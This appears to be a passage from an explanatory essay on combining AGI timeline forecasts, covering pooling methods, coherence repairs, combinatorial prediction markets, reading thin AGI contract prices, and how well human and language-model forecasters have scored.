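The weights w add up to 1. The headline date is when F reaches 50%, which is generally not the average of the forecasters' 50% dates. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain of 2030 and another of 2100. Averaging their dates gives 2065, a year that neither considers likely. Averaging their curves gives a probability of about 50% that the milestone will have been reached by any given year between 2030 and 2100, which at least preserves the disagreement.

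AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so this method can't represent someone who thinks the milestone may never arrive. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, none more than about half a century ahead, so the survey's date of 2116 for the full automation of labour also depends heavily on extrapolation.

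Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. It ranks everyone's latest forecasts from 1 (oldest) to N (newest) and weights forecast k in proportion to e^√k. It then takes the weighted median for yes-or-no questions and the weighted average of the forecasters' probability distributions for date questions.

The weights fall off so quickly that, of the 1,674 forecasters on the weak question in August 2025, the 55 or so with the newest forecasts held half the total weight. A few dozen people can therefore move the community's date a long way, and the date may shift just because different people have updated, even if no one has changed their mind.

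A simpler approach is to average the waiting times. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a discussion of forecasts by the group Samotsvety, includes an argument for using the geometric mean of the years remaining, because a forecaster seems about as likely to guess double the true wait as half of it. Waits of 5 and 20 years would then average 10 years, instead of the 12.5 given by the arithmetic mean. The argument explicitly doesn't extend to probabilities, whose geometric means can be inconsistent. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 90% and 30%, the geometric mean is 52%. Their probabilities that it won't happen are 10% and 70%, with a geometric mean of 26%, so the two results don't add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem.

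### Pool first or multiply first?

Anyone combining forecasts of a conjunctive milestone must also choose when to pool them. Suppose forecaster A gives each of two independent components a 90% chance, and forecaster B gives each 30%. One option is to pool the forecasts for each component and then multiply the results. The other is to multiply each forecaster's probabilities and then pool the products.

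| Method (illustration) | Pool, then multiply | Multiply, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60% × 60% = 36% | (81% + 9%)/2 = 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 66% × 66% = 44% | 39%, from 81% and 9% |

Multiplying first gives the higher answer with the mean and the lower answer with the geometric mean of odds. B's 9% pulls the geometric mean down because it is much further from even odds than A's 81%.

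For the mean, the size of the gap has a simple formula:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance of the forecasts

The covariance is positive when the person who is more optimistic about one component is also more optimistic about the other. Here it is 0.09, the difference between 45% and 36%. If A had instead said 90% and 30%, and B 30% and 90%, the covariance would be −0.09. Pooling first would still give 36%, but multiplying first would give 27%.

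Multiplying first and then averaging amounts to assuming that either A or B is right, with even odds, much like the fast and slow worlds. Success on the first component then raises the pooled forecast for the second from 60% to 75% (45% divided by 60%), even though A and B both considered the components independent.

If A and B disagree only because each made unrelated errors on each component, it's better to pool first, so that the errors can cancel out before the components are multiplied. But much of the disagreement about AI concerns how fast the whole field will advance, which affects every component, so it's usually better to multiply first when pooling with a mean. That requires each person's answers to all the components, which platforms don't provide if they publish only a pooled figure for each question.

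### Repairing forecasts that contradict each other

Medians can contradict one another even when no forecaster does. In this invented example, each row is consistent:

| Illustration | Component 1 | Component 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Forecaster B | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 40% |

If each of the two components has a 90% chance, the chance of both must be at least 80%, by the lower Fréchet bound, but the median forecast for both is 40%.

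Joel Predd and colleagues proposed a general repair in 2008. It looks for the set of probabilities that obeys all the rules of probability and is as close as possible to what the forecasters said, measured by the sum of the squared differences. For the three medians, it has to minimise

(x − 0.9)^2 + (y − 0.9)^2 + (z − 0.4)^2

subject to z being at least x + y − 1. The answer is 77% for each component and 53% for both.

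The repaired forecasts are more accurate whatever happens, as measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors (lower is better). The score falls from 0.38 to 0.33 if both components come true, from 0.98 to 0.93 if only one does, and from 1.78 to 1.46 if neither does. The improvement is guaranteed because the repair moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent probabilities. All consistent probabilities together form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), which includes every possible outcome. Moving from outside a convex set to its nearest point reduces the distance to every point in the set.

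The method also lets people skip questions, so an expert on robotics doesn't have to forecast a language exam. But it doesn't identify which forecast was wrong. If the three people had thought hard about the components and only guessed the figure for both together, the repair would still lower the good forecasts to fit the bad one, unless someone gave the careful forecasts more weight. As the number of events grows, checking every combination becomes impossible, so Predd and colleagues enforce the rules on small groups of related events.

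### Markets that keep their prices consistent

In an ordinary prediction market, each contract has its own buyers and sellers, and nothing forces the price of a contract on two milestones both being reached to be consistent with the prices of the contracts on each one. In 2003, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described an alternative in which an automatic market maker holds a probability for every possible combination of outcomes and calculates all its prices from that table. When a trader changes any price, including a conditional one, the market maker adjusts the rest to keep them consistent.

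In the version that people use most, a trader who moves an event's probability from p to q receives

b × ln(q/p) if the event happens

b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't

where ln is the natural logarithm and b sets the size of the stakes. As an illustration, let b be $100. A trader who thinks 36% is too low for a two-part milestone and raises it to 45% gains $22.31 if the milestone happens and loses $15.15 if it doesn't. Traders expect to gain most by moving the price to their own honest probability.

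The market's sponsor covers any loss, which for n yes-or-no components that start at even odds is at most b × n × ln 2. If b is $100, that is $277 for four components and $693 for ten. The difficulty is that the table doubles in size with each added component. Four components have 16 combinations, ten have 1,024, and a hundred have more than a million trillion trillion. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2008 that calculating exact prices is intractable in general. SciCast, a science forecasting market that George Mason University ran until 2015, handled hundreds of questions by storing only the direct links between them.

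A market on a typical AI milestone could still run, since any computer can handle a table of 1,024 numbers. It would be harder to find enough people who want to trade on whether an AI that builds a model car will also pass a two-hour Turing test.

### Do the new combination bets cover AI?

Kalshi and Polymarket now sell "combos", single contracts that pay out in full only if several outcomes all happen. Bookmakers call them parlays. Unlike Hanson's market, combos have no central table. According to Polymarket's *How Combos Work*, a user asks for a price, professional traders have 400 milliseconds to offer one, and the user has ten seconds to accept the best offer.

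Demand for combos is large but comes mainly from sport. Breen, in *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season*, cites a combo volume of $13.78 billion on Kalshi in July 2026, about a third of the exchange's total. Polymarket's US app launched combos in August for sports only, from American football to darts, with two to ten outcomes in each.

Elsewhere the coverage is less clear, though nothing suggests that it includes AI:

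- Polymarket's *Get combo markets* describes a catalogue of the outcomes that users can combine, but doesn't list the categories. Its one example is a World Cup football match.
- ClawHub's *Polymarket Combo Builder*, a page for an outside software tool, described combos as covering "sports markets today".
- Kalshi's *Combos* mentions "sports, entertainment, and more", and notes that events usually become eligible close to their start, which hardly suits a milestone with no start time.
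- *Can you do Parlays on Polymarket?*, a promotional page on the football site Goal.com, adds politics, crypto and pop culture. It also claims that each extra outcome raises a combo's price, which is backwards, so it is a poor source.

The price of a combo on AI milestones would show forecasters how closely traders think the milestones are linked. If two components cost 60 cents each and the pair cost 45 cents, the prices would imply a 75% chance of the second given the first. Professional traders have good reason to avoid quoting such a price. *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that outcomes that move together are much harder to price and leave the seller exposed to better-informed buyers. In August, Kalshi began charging professional traders a fee on combos but exempted combos of unrelated American football outcomes. AI milestones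 are closely related, and a few people inside the laboratories know far more about them than any professional trader does.

If a player never enters the game, Kalshi usually settles that part of a combo at its last fair price, and the combo pays the product of its parts. A combo with one part settled at 70 cents and two parts that succeeded pays 70 cents. A question about an AI milestone could treat a discontinued test the same way instead of being annulled. The result would be slightly wrong if the test disappeared early. In the four-component illustration, robotics had a 50% chance by itself but a 61% chance once the other three had succeeded, so a combo that fixed the robotics part at 50 cents before the other results came in would pay too little.

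### Reading an AGI price as a probability

Real-money AGI contracts exist only for single events, and few people trade them. In June 2026, Struct showed that Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year had attracted 504 traders and $78,000 in trades since it opened. The latest 25 entries in its trading record spanned six days and totaled about $280. By comparison, a Polymarket contract on whether Nvidia would be the world's largest company at the end of June had drawn over $3 million.

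The usual reason for trusting a market price is that well-informed people will bet against a bad one until it improves. Thin trading weakens that reason, though it doesn't prove the price wrong. The contract was priced at around 12 cents, so a trader sure that OpenAI would announce nothing could buy No at 88 cents and earn almost 14% in under seven months. That return is good, but with only about $9,000 of liquidity, the trade would hardly be worth a professional's time.

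On contracts with distant deadlines, a wrong price can persist because traders must wait so long to be paid. Suppose a trader puts the chance of an OpenAI announcement before 2030 at 35%, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and would be paid at the end of 2029. In April 2026, the trader would buy Yes only below 29 cents, and No only if Yes cost more than 46 cents. The actual price was 44 cents, so this trader would have had no reason to bet against it, despite thinking it nine points too high. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, which, where it applies, narrows the range of prices at which the trader wouldn't bet.

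Even a perfectly accurate price would give only the probability that the company announces AGI. A price of 12% is consistent with a 20% chance of AGI, if the company would announce it 50% of the time when it had AGI and 2.5% of the time when it did not. The same price is also consistent with a 2% chance of AGI and a company that is quick to claim it.

Prices for different deadlines allow a simple check, since an event can't be more likely to happen by April than by July of the same year. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* gives Kalshi's prices on 28 March 2026. The table also has the June prices for the same contract.

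| Any company announces AGI before | 28 March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 51% | |
| July 2028 | 48% | |
| January 2029 | 56% | 64% |
| January 2030 | 57% | 71% |
| January 2031 | 62% | 73% |

The first two March prices fail the check. In theory, a trader could buy Yes for July at 48 cents and No for April at 49 cents, paying 97 cents for a guaranteed return of at least a dollar. But Kalshi's usual fee is 7% of p × (1 − p) per contract, or about 3.5 cents for the pair, which is more than the guaranteed profit of 3 cents. The two prices may also come from trades made at different times. Predd's method would set both at 49.5%.

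The later rows aren't contradictory, but the differences between them are too erratic to mean much. The March prices imply a 1% chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and a 5% chance that it comes in 2030. The June prices imply 7% and 2%. It is hard to think of news that would cause that change, so it's best to treat differences of a few points between deadlines as noise.

A second check compares two contracts. If their rules match, "OpenAI announces before 2030" can't be more likely than "any company announces before 2030". Solflare had the first at 44% in early April, and the second was at 57% a few days earlier, so the prices are consistent. The 13-point difference would be the chance that another company announces before 2030 and OpenAI doesn't.

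However, the contracts' rules differ slightly. The any-company contract requires an official and explicit statement, while the OpenAI contract doesn't. A vague claim by OpenAI could therefore settle the OpenAI contract but not the any-company contract. If traders thought that likely enough, the OpenAI price could be higher without any contradiction.

### Averaging dates for different events

Some websites average the many imperfect forecasts available. The table uses Metaculus medians from October 2025 and a Manifold median that The Information reported, probably late that year.

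| Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | October 2027 |
| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test (Metaculus) | May 2029 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | June 2033 |
| AGI (Manifold) | About the start of 2036 |
| Average of the four | About August 2031 |

No one forecast August 2031 for any of these events. The forecasts in the first and last rows are for different milestones and could both be right, so the gap between them isn't an error that averaging could cancel out.

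Such an average can also move the wrong way. If an AI met the criteria for weakly general AI and the website dropped the resolved question from its list, the headline date for AGI would move 16 months later, to about December 2032, which is the average for the other three questions.

Averaging dates makes sense when the forecasts concern the same event, use the same criteria and treat answers of "never" the same way. If the events differ, the average can still track expectations, like a stock market index, provided the list of forecasts and their weights stay fixed. Its level would mean little, but a fall of two years would show that expectations had generally moved earlier. Another option is to convert the dates to a common milestone before averaging them, by asking forecasters how long after weakly general AI they expect general AI to arrive. This gap is a new forecast, and could be as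 uncertain as the old ones.

Agreement between platforms is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their forecasts are not fully independent. Traders read the surveys, many people forecast on several sites, and everyone reacts to the same new models. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, markets and computing-based models as independent methods, and consider the shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal because all three show it. But all three may reflect the same mistake.

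### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasts for AGI have no track record, but some shorter-term AI forecasts do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on five benchmarks. Forecasters were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and fairly close on tests of computer use and software repair. The computer-use result later rose from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the comparison for that benchmark relied on a figure that has since changed.

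They did worst on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen people, Epoch AI suspects that some relied on a feeling that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend, while others expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. The second group was forecasting both that a model would be capable and that its developer would publish the result, and seems to have been too pessimistic about publication.

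Language models are becoming forecasters too. In each of four quarters, Metaculus gave the same questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best language-model bots. A score below zero means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Quarter | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
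| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The score is logarithmic. In the last quarter, the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for instance 61% instead of 50%. The professionals' lead was clear in three of the four quarters but could have been chance in the other. The growing gap doesn't show that the bots got worse, because the questions changed each quarter and the intervals overlap.

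In May 2026, professional forecasters still led the best model by about 16 points on Metaculus' running leaderboard. If past progress continued linearly, bots would catch up around June 2027. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, a similar extrapolation from October 2025 suggested that bots would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Several papers claim that bots have already reached that level, but most tested them on past events, which risks leaking the answers.

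Pooling forecasts helps bots as well as people. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize-winning bot makers combined several forecasts for each question. Metaculus also tried a correction called Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one fitted number and adds a second. When the multiplier is above 1 and nothing is added, this is called extremising. The correction lowered the bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but statistically significant improvement.

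Metaculus could fit those numbers because it had two quarters of resolved questions. The questions covered many subjects besides AI and resolved quickly enough to be scored within a tournament. A bot that matches the professionals in 2027 will have shown that it can forecast events a few months away, but neither the bot nor the professionals will have a record on milestones that may take 15 years.
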